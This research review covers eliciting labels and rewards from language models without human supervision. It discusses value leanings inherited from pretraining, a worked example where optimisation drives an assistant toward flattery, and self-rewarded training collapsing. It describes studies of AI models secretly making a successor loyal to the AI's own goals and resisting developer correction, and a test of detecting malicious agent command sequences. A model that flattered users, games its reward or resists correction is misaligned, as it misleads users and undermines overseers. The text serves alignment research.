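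In other respects the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might more easily distinguish the requested concept from competing ones. The tasks were mostly factual. None of the methods fine-tuned the model on its own labels, whereas the original ICM paper did. ICM might also behave differently from bootstrapping, although mutual predictability would probably favor a pattern as regular as "the left-wing statements are true".

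### Contested claims mixed with mathematics

When a question has no correct answer, a good method should report low confidence. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of political claims and solutions to mathematics problems. They took the political claims from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn them into questions with answers. One question was how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the answer was that it is a fundamental part of personal liberty and self-defense.

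Each method gave every item a truth score. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims somewhere in between. To measure this, the researchers computed

relative confidence = ½·Var(G) / (½·Var(G) + ½·Var(P) + ¼·(μ_G − μ_P)²)

Here G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions and P is the set for the political claims. Var is the variance, or spread, of the scores, and μ is their average. The result is 1 if the political claims all score exactly in the middle of the mathematics scores, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution.

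Every unsupervised method, and every method that used labels from an easier task, scored below 0.6. When the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores spread about four-fifths as widely as the mathematics scores. The methods' scores indicated about as much confidence on politics as on mathematics. Some of the methods scored a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, so poor performance on mathematics doesn't explain all of the low results.

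The low values have two different causes, which the formula does not distinguish. According to Canavan and colleagues, some of the probes had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, so we can learn little about moral judgment from them. The researchers concede that the two kinds of item were unrealistically easy to tell apart. Other methods, including bootstrapping, treated the political claims like ordinary factual ones. As noted earlier, bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

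Bootstrapping may have produced this uniformity from a much weaker lean. Any political claim used as an example in the next prompt is presented there as settled. If slightly more of the liberal claims start out labeled "True", the model can extend that pattern to the remaining claims. The result doesn't show where the initial lean came from. The pretraining text may favor liberal answers, or the model may predict that someone who marks claims true or false is liberal.

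This experiment implies that filtering by a model's confidence is a poor way to keep its moral positions out of a reward. A developer who wants no position on assisted dying might discard the comparisons on which the model is unsure, but that filter would have kept many of the political claims here. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would then score one side above the other on contested questions, and nothing would mark those labels as different from the ones on arithmetic.

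The model seems to contain the information needed to do better. Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe to give contested claims a score of 0.5, and it separated correct from incorrect solutions while keeping the political scores near the middle. But someone first had to specify which claims were contested, which is itself a value judgment because people disagree about which moral questions are open.

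### Ensembles and labels from an easier task

Canavan and colleagues explored two improvements. The first combines many predictors, in the hope that at least some track the right concept. The second adds correct labels from a much easier task, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. A concept of truth learned on those statements might carry over to harder ones and help exclude irrelevant features.

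Each ensemble combined 128 or 256 probes, which used either random directions in the model's activity or the leading directions from PCA. In the fully unsupervised version, a new probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. In the mixed version, the weights depended on how well each probe did on the number statements. A simpler mixed method trained one probe both to satisfy CCS on the hard data and to fit the correct labels on the easy data.

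The gains were real but unreliable. PCA ensembles were the only methods whose labels followed factual accuracy more closely than political side, but Canavan and colleagues report that toxicity still influenced the ensembles' labels on the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was worse than other methods at recognizing correct solutions. Other researchers had proposed normalizing clusters of examples to counter salient features, but this made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

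Labels from the easier task helped most in a test about security. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. In practice nearly all such sequences would be safe, so Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data that was 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often each method rated a safe sequence as more trustworthy than a malicious one. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained only on number statements scored 87%, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, the same probe scored only 67%. The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as length.

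This approach has an inherent weakness for questions about values, because the easy cases are those on which the developer's intent, the text distribution and the predicted human verdict agree. Labels on these cases can exclude a rule about exclamation marks, but what is most salient to the model would still determine which of the three the reward follows on the weak poem.

A reader of Shrivastava and colleagues' work worried that developers would settle for a minimal fix, such as adding a few thousand training examples aimed at whichever weakness a benchmark had exposed. One of the researchers replied that solving 90% of the problem would be valuable if the solution also worked on new tests written by other people. But developers want unsupervised methods for cases where they have no correct labels to check against. Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a method's failure can go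 unnoticed until it does serious damage.

### Value questions on which groups disagree

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test elicited labels on value questions where the developer, the public and the training text give known and different answers. The closest is Mahbub and colleagues' study of countries and political parties. To see whether ICM's labels were useful, they showed the labels as examples to an assistant version of the model and had it predict each group's answers to new questions. Its predictions improved a great deal for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and they got worse for Brazil.

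Where the labels were wrong, the model had evidently learned a picture of the group that didn't match the group's answers to pollsters. Mahbub and colleagues attribute this to sparse or biased text about people with little presence on the internet. That explanation is plausible for Nigeria, but Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest accuracy, and there is plenty of text by and about the British. The study does not show whose opinion the model would give if the prompt named nobody.

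*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* asked for moral judgments without specifying whose, but most of its golden labels reflect what annotators agreed on. In its human rights test, ICM reduced errors by more than 60% for statements about groups defined by race, appearance or wealth, and by much less for those defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. ICM may work less well on contested subjects, since people disagree sharply about rights in the last three areas and the training text may contain the same disagreement. However, the study didn't measure disagreement, and it is unclear how many of its "errors" reflect bias.

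A direct test looks feasible. It would need a developer's written rule, a survey of the public on the same cases, and a model with public training text, such as the OLMo models that Mahbub and colleagues studied. Researchers could pick cases on which the three sources give different answers, including some about whether an assistant should accept correction. They could then elicit labels with a prompt that names the developer, one that names the public and one that names neither. The labels from the last prompt would show whose answer the model gives by default.

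## Measurements of the values in reward models, and of whose opinions they match

Reward models trained on human labels can also show how much a pretrained model contributes to a reward, because each starts as a language model and is then trained to score answers. If two reward models are trained on the same labels but start from different language models, a systematic difference between their values has to come from the language models.

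### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten openly available reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models started from versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preferences scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

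Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing and in seven when it was about the "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English, but the pattern remained after controlling for sentiment. People who compare answers have no obvious reason to reward common words, so Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from pretraining. If so, part of the reward reflects how often people write a word rather than how much they value what it stands for.

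These first results left the role of the pretrained model uncertain. The reward models' places on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, explained most of the similarities between their rankings, and the language model they started from explained little more. But the three highest-placed of the ten models were all based on Gemma, so the two explanations were hard to separate.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly, using dictionaries that psychologists have compiled to measure values in text. One dictionary lists words for *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". It also lists words for *communion*, the forming and keeping of relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best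 thing and half about the worst, and recorded the ranks that leading Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models gave the words.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This reversal matters because it wouldn't appear if a model simply gave a class of words high scores whatever the question. Some other results failed this check. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both kinds of question, which doesn't suggest that they value authority.

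The agency and communion differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the family that favored a class of words would be higher than a random one from the other family about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. The difference is also only relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words. But reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, so a difference at the top of the list may matter more than the averages suggest.

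### The same split in the pretrained models

To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same questions. The assistant versions differed in the same way as the reward models. So did the pretrained versions, which means the difference existed before either company trained its model to be an assistant.

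Pretrained models seem to represent moral distinctions in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven pretrained models and found signals for every moral category it tested in every model, although the threshold for counting a signal was not far above chance. Post-training didn't create these signals, but it strengthened some and weakened others, in ways that depended on the model family.

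Christian and colleagues also compared the two language models as if one were the result of reinforcement learning on the other. The usual form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalizes a model for straying from its starting point. In theory, it ends with a model that gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π_r(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

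r₁→₂(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. (The published formula has β where the first equation requires 1/β, which changes only the scale.) An answer gets a high reward if model 2 assigns it a much higher probability than model 1 does. Unlike the endogenous reward, which uses a single model's probabilities, this reward measures how two models differ.

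In practice, the largest ratios belong to junk that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in log-probabilities by the average of the two probabilities, which they call p and q:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word whose probability rises from 5% to 50% scores 0.63, while a fragment of code whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million scores almost zero, even though its ratio is far larger. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked all ten highest.

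They then applied it to the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the question about the greatest thing ever. Among the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest in the direction of Llama, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The split is therefore not limited to small models, though these pairings use only one question.

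### How much preference data it takes to shrink the difference

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

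The researchers also trained reward models on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them close together. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favored communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they remained distant from both other families after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

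None of these experiments used elicited labels, so extending their results to elicited rewards is an inference. Preference data brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based models closer because both had to fit the same outside standard. If Llama and Gemma each label the data themselves, they no longer share that standard. A pretrained model's leanings can then enter the reward twice, through the labels and through the model that learns from them. If tens of thousands of preference pairs leave part of those leanings in place, a reward with no human labels has less to correct them.

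This inference is tentative for two reasons. Naming the greatest thing in the world is a very different task from comparing two replies to a customer, so a model that leans towards "Freedom" may label most replies the same way as one that leans towards "Love". The wording of the labeling question is also a shared standard, which could make the models' labels more similar if they understand "helpful" in the same way.

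Human labels can also introduce distortions. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those of a website where visitors vote on which of two things they rank higher. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness taught the models to avoid mentioning certain groups. An elicited reward might not have this fault.

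Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the first equation above amplifies small gaps in reward when β is large. Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward for one is higher by 0.2. With β = 10, the trained assistant gives that answer 88% of the time.

### Experiments that change the training text

Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their training text, so the split between them is only circumstantial evidence that the text distribution shapes a reward. Experiments that change only the text give stronger evidence.

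Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-humans as evil, about 9% of the total. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then gave each model more than 4,000 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

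| Text about AI | Misaligned choices on dilemmas with matching documents | On dilemmas without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had written thousands of synthetic documents for each dilemma in the middle column, so the improvement there could partly come from practice on those dilemmas. That explanation does not apply to the last column, because no synthetic documents covered its dilemmas.

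This partly answers whether pretraining text makes a model more likely to accept or resist a developer's corrections. Removing ordinary web text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points, so that text pushes a model towards resisting. But the model trained on ordinary text did not clearly favor resistance overall, because its rate of misaligned choices was close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

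The dilemmas also differ from labeling, because Tice and colleagues designed them to measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will act, while an elicited reward depends on which answer the model judges to be better. A model may predict an action without judging it to be better, just as someone who has read many novels about murderous computers may expect the next fictional computer to be murderous without approving of it. To learn how the text affects a reward, one would have to ask the same models which of the two actions is more harmless.

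The effects weakened but survived post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, and the one trained on extra examples of good conduct did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly was better aligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may suppress bad conduct more easily if a model has a clear concept of it. If they are right, adding text about a value can have effects other than making the model hold that value.

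Models' political stances also resemble those in their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training collection it examined, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.2. For the pretrained OLMo 3, whose training text is public, the model's stances correlated with those in the text at 0.91. Fine-tuning on conversations raised the correlation only to 0.96. The correlation doesn't show that the text caused the stances, but it gives some support to the explanation that bootstrapping marked every liberal answer as correct because the pretraining text leans liberal.

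*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides a causal test by comparing two copies of the model Qwen3-8B, one trained further on political articles from Wikipedia and the other on articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both copies then debated with users of different political views. The Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' positions about 13 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions, while the Grokipedia copy adopted right-wing users' positions about one point more often. The prompts, users and debates were identical, so the 14-point shift came from the articles. Both copies had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of other text, and using different text from the start might have produced a larger shift.

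Text can also convey a value without stating it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, wrote about 2,500 documents in which institutions that consider animal welfare get better results. None contained an instruction to care about animals. After training on such documents, a small Llama model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied about 27 times as much text as the questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

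Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found an even more fragile effect. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, and trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In one version the dispatchers follow an egalitarian charter, and in the other they maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model acted about 90% of the time on the one its documents had described. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favored profit over the charter, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time.

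Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs, while 164 examples were enough to undo the effect of a large amount of text, probably because those examples directly addressed the conflict. Ordinary preference data rarely includes a choice between freedom and love. Whether a leaning survives may depend less on how much data follows than on whether any of it contradicts the leaning. Elicited labels are unlikely to contradict it, because the model that has the leaning also writes the labels.

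When asked, the dispatcher model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter nearly as often as the model that followed it. A model's answers to questions about its values therefore do not reliably predict its choices.

### Whose opinions the models match

Surveys of public opinion allow a direct comparison between models and people, but a model can match people's opinions in several senses. Suppose half of a country is secular and half is devout, and 80% of the secular half and 30% of the devout half want the law to permit assisted dying. Overall support is 55%. A model that gives support a probability of 55% matches the population's average, although it resembles neither group. A model that gives it 80% matches secular people. A third model might predict whichever group the prompt names, giving 80% for secular people and 30% for devout people, regardless of its answer when the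 prompt names no group.

Whether a model's opinions match an average or a particular group by default is evidence about the text distribution, because the prompt doesn't specify whose opinion to give. Forecasting a human judge's verdict requires the ability to predict on request, which a model can have without using it when it labels data.

Researchers have measured models' default opinions since 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, which pairs Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, added other countries. Both were designed for language models, but *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied OpinionQA and PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI systems, to seven reward models.

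Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry formula does for two answers. For questions whose answers have a natural order, Elle measured a model's match with a group by dividing the distance between their answer distributions by the largest possible distance, then subtracting the result from 1. If 50% of a group support a policy, 20% are unsure and 30% oppose it, a model that gives those answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has a match of 0.85.

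A model with no opinion can still score high on this measure. In the same example, a model that scored all three answers equally would have a match of 0.90. On PRISM, the reward models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether the model with the highest match shared people's opinions or merely scored the answers more equally.

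The study of word rankings gives a less favorable picture. Christian and colleagues used a website that had collected 1.8 million votes from about 12,500 visitors. The rank correlation between visitors and reward models averaged 0.29, so they ordered a random pair of items the same way about 64% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other more often, about 78% of the time. Compared with the visitors, the models undervalued "Universe", "Gravity" and "Breathing", and overvalued abstractions such as "Unconditional love". The visitors weren't a representative sample, however, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

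Pretrained models may match people in general better than finished assistants do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions by the probability each gave to people's actual choices. The pretrained version did better in almost every pair, though the average differences were small (Cohen's d between 0.07 and 0.14). Across successive generations of Qwen models, the pretrained versions became more humanlike and their lead over the post-trained versions grew. A pretrained model is therefore a reasonable tool for forecasting what people will choose, which is necessary for the predicted human verdict. The comparison covers people in general, not any particular group.

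Elle found that the overall match depended more on the reward model than on the group. But the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, especially by income and political party. They best matched people from the American South with little formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, as did those who identified with neither major party.

These people probably didn't write most of the training text or supply most of the human labels. They may match because their answers are more evenly spread, which would bring them closer to a model that favors no answer strongly. A close match with a group is therefore weak evidence that a reward holds the group's values. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the order may have changed.

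Elle told the reward models which group to represent with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the group and its answer. None of these reliably improved the match, and most models did better without them. Pretrained models seem better at predicting a named group's answers, judging by how well ICM's labels predicted Republicans' and Democrats' answers in Mahbub and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and measures, but training a model to score answers on one scale would plausibly weaken its ability to predict who would give them.

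Dierking and colleagues observed such a loss during training, in language models instead of reward models. They trained models to favor one side of everyday dilemmas whose two reasonable answers reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Early in training, the models already chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when the prompt asked them to. They rarely refused, and usually failed because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested value. Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so a model's default and its ability to represent other people are at least partly separate.

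Some elicitation methods repeatedly train a model on its own labels. If those labels favor one side of a contested question, as the labels from bootstrapping did in politics, this training might make the model worse at predicting the other side. This is a conjecture, because Dierking and colleagues chose the favored side themselves and deliberately made the training one-sided. If it holds, an elicited reward that at first predicts many people's verdicts could come to express a single fixed opinion.

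### How much depends on the wording

All of these measurements assume that a model's choice reveals something stable. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with choices that have no right answer. They asked five finished assistants to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They worded each choice in 50 ways that a person would consider nearly equivalent, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?" and "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?" Each model made 20,000 choices for each kind of item, with every pair presented in both orders.

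All the models shared some preferences, including for larger numbers and recently popular names. Other preferences depended on presentation. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Changes in wording strengthened some preferences and weakened or reversed others, often for no reason the researchers could see. Wording typically accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in choices. Gemini 3 Flash, however, showed no significant sensitivity to wording for numbers or names and only a little for cities.

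Measurements of reward models also need to be checked across different wordings and formats, although a model may be steadier on moral questions that people have discussed at length than it is when choosing a number. The split between Llama and Gemma held up across 54 wordings, and Tice and colleagues averaged over eight formats. Elle's main results come from a single format, so the order of groups might be different with another.

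Elicited labels usually depend on a single wording too, and coherent labels don't guarantee that the model understood the wording as intended. Blumer and colleagues also measured how well the choices under each wording fitted a single ranking from best to worst. When they asked which number the model would "personally fancy", about a third of the choices contradicted the best-fitting ranking. When they asked which number it would "put first", only 0.2% did, apparently because the model took the question as a request to sort the numbers by size. A developer who picked the wording with the more coherent labels would have picked the one that the model misunderstood.

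## Training runs: what an assistant learns from an elicited reward

The values in a reward affect users only through an assistant trained on it. Wen and colleagues trained two chat assistants at Anthropic on elicited rewards and compared each with a control whose reward came from human labels. The first version of their paper describes one run, the current version describes the other, and the results differ.

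### Two runs with Claude models

In the current version, the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 5,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a copy of Sonnet on these labels to get a reward model and, as a control, trained another copy on production-grade human labels. Each reward model then scored an assistant's answers over 250,000 training episodes, on prompts that involved mathematics, code or following instructions. Both assistants then answered the prompts in RewardBench, and Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the answers.

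The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one with the elicited reward scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat prompts.

In the first version, Wen and colleagues reported a win for the elicited reward, with older models and a much shorter run.

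| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Model that produced the labels | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Comparisons | Nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Model that became the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Elicited reward model's accuracy on RewardBench | 75.0%, against 72.2% with human labels | About 79%, lower than with human labels |
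| Evaluator of the assistants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model | Claude 4 Opus's reward model |
| Result for the assistant with the elicited reward | Won 60% of comparisons with the control | Equal to the control on average |

In the first run, ICM labeled only 6,000 comparisons. A preliminary reward model, trained on those 6,000, labeled the rest, more than 98% of the total. The control was also much weaker than the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which had much longer training on more data and won 92% of comparisons against the control. The 60% result therefore shows that elicited labels can beat human labels in a short run with a small model, but not that they can replace a developer's full process.

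Tests of the reward models in the current version suggest why the advantage disappeared. With 5,000 comparisons, elicited labels were slightly better than human ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, most reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66%. Sonnet evidently learned something from the human labels that its own labels lacked. Wen and colleagues still expect elicited labels to be better than human ones once models are far better than people at a task. Two models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

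Sonnet's elicited reward model was worse than the control at picking the better answer in RewardBench, yet the assistant trained on it scored higher on chat. The two tests use different standards, because a reward model's accuracy is measured against RewardBench's labels, while the Opus reward model scored the assistants.

### What a high score from the evaluator shows

A production reward model presumably reflects the developer's intent, along with any errors in the human labels it learned from. It could have favored either assistant in this comparison. If it learned from human labels like those used to train the control, it should favor the control, which would make the tie more impressive. But it also started as one of Anthropic's pretrained models and may share leanings with Sonnet. Christian and colleagues found that such leanings can survive training on tens of thousands of preference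 pairs. A leaning common to Sonnet and Opus would enter the elicited labels and then receive a high score, while human labels would partly correct it in the control. That could explain the higher chat scores even if the elicited labels reflected Anthropic's intent no better than the human labels did.

An evaluator built on another developer's pretrained model would reduce the risk of shared leanings. People with relevant expertise could test whether the automated judgments are good. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including the strongest models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A much smaller reward model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models. In this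 field, at least, the ratings contained information about expert taste that even very capable models lacked.

Independent evaluation should also include cases where the three candidate answers disagree, because an average over ordinary prompts hides these disagreements. A developer who wants candor could count how often each assistant tells a poet that a weak poem is weak, and compare the counts with a written rule.

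### How optimization magnifies a small error

The flattering comment on a weak poem shows how a small flaw in the labels can come to dominate an assistant's behavior. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The labeling model compares candid comments with flattering ones and picks the flattering one 55% of the time. The developer would always have picked the candid one.
2. The reward model learns scores that fit these choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference means a gap of 0.2 points, so a flattering comment gets 1.2 and a candid one 1.0. A vague comment, which the labels clearly disfavor, gets 0.
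3. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant writes vague comments 60% of the time, candid ones 35% and flattering ones 5%.
4. The formula for reinforcement learning in the previous section gives the shares after training. A larger β means that the developer restrains the optimization less.

| β | Vague | Candid | Flattering | Average reward | Average score from a candor-favoring evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
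| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 16% | 69% | 15% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1% | 71% | 28% | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0% | 49% | 51% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 1.18 | 1.02 |

At first the assistant improves by the developer's standard, because candid comments replace vague ones. Once the vague comments are gone, the assistant can gain reward only by replacing candid comments with flattering ones. The odds of flattery over candor grow by 22% with every unit of β. The average reward rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to detect the shift to flattery.

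The last column shows the average score from an evaluator that shares the developer's preference, giving 1.2 to candor and 1.0 to flattery. This average falls by only a tenth between β = 5 and β = 20, while the share of flattering comments rises from 28% to 89%. An evaluator with the right preferences can therefore still give a good average score after a large change in behavior.

The example also shows how an assistant's behavior can differ from the distribution of its training text. If the labels were split 55 to 45 in favor of flattery because the training text was, the reward model would reflect that split accurately, but optimizing the assistant against that reward would lead it to flatter almost everyone.

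### Training on a model's own votes and confidence

Researchers have mostly studied longer training with self-generated rewards in mathematics, where they can check the reward against correct answers. In a common design, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program takes the most frequent final answer as the label, and training rewards the solutions that reached it. Other designs reward the model for being confident in what it writes.

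*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all such rewards strengthen the preferences that the model started with. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when votes set the reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback loop that starts when a wrong answer wins the vote. Training rewards the solutions that agree with the wrong answer and gives nothing to the correct ones, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin.

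Performance usually rises before it falls. He et al. saw this pattern with every method they tried, and found that the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training helps as long as the model's confident answers tend to be correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), prolonged training on votes or confidence failed with every model except one that specialized in mathematics. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. A small Llama model got worse at mathematics while its training reward kept rising, as in the invented example.

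*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the worst case, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems that were too hard for it. Nearly all the majority-vote answers were wrong. The model's solutions came to agree with each other almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. In earlier work, He and colleagues found that small datasets prevent collapse even when all the initial preferences are wrong. This dataset was also small, so small datasets evidently do not always prevent collapse.

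Growing agreement is therefore a poor measure of progress. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster when a model trained on votes than when it trained on correct answers, and that accuracy leveled off soon after agreement reached its limit. Wrong votes seem to cause the damage, since replacing some of them with correct labels greatly reduced collapse in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that filters for discarding doubtful votes also help, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

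Training on votes works despite these feedback loops, which is surprising. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training step adds up adjustments from many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If the labels are wrong in unrelated ways, the errors cancel. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined adjustment made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

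Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between the adjustment under various rewards and the adjustment under correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means training moves the model away from correct answers.

| Reward | Share of answers with the wrong reward | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
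| Correct labels, some flipped by a rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| An existing learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| The answer's length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The value above 1 is sampling error. Random flips weaken the adjustment but don't change its direction. If the same number of flips follow a rule, they change its direction sharply, because the errors add up across problems, and a larger batch doesn't help. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail wherever a model's errors follow a common pattern, as with widespread misconceptions.

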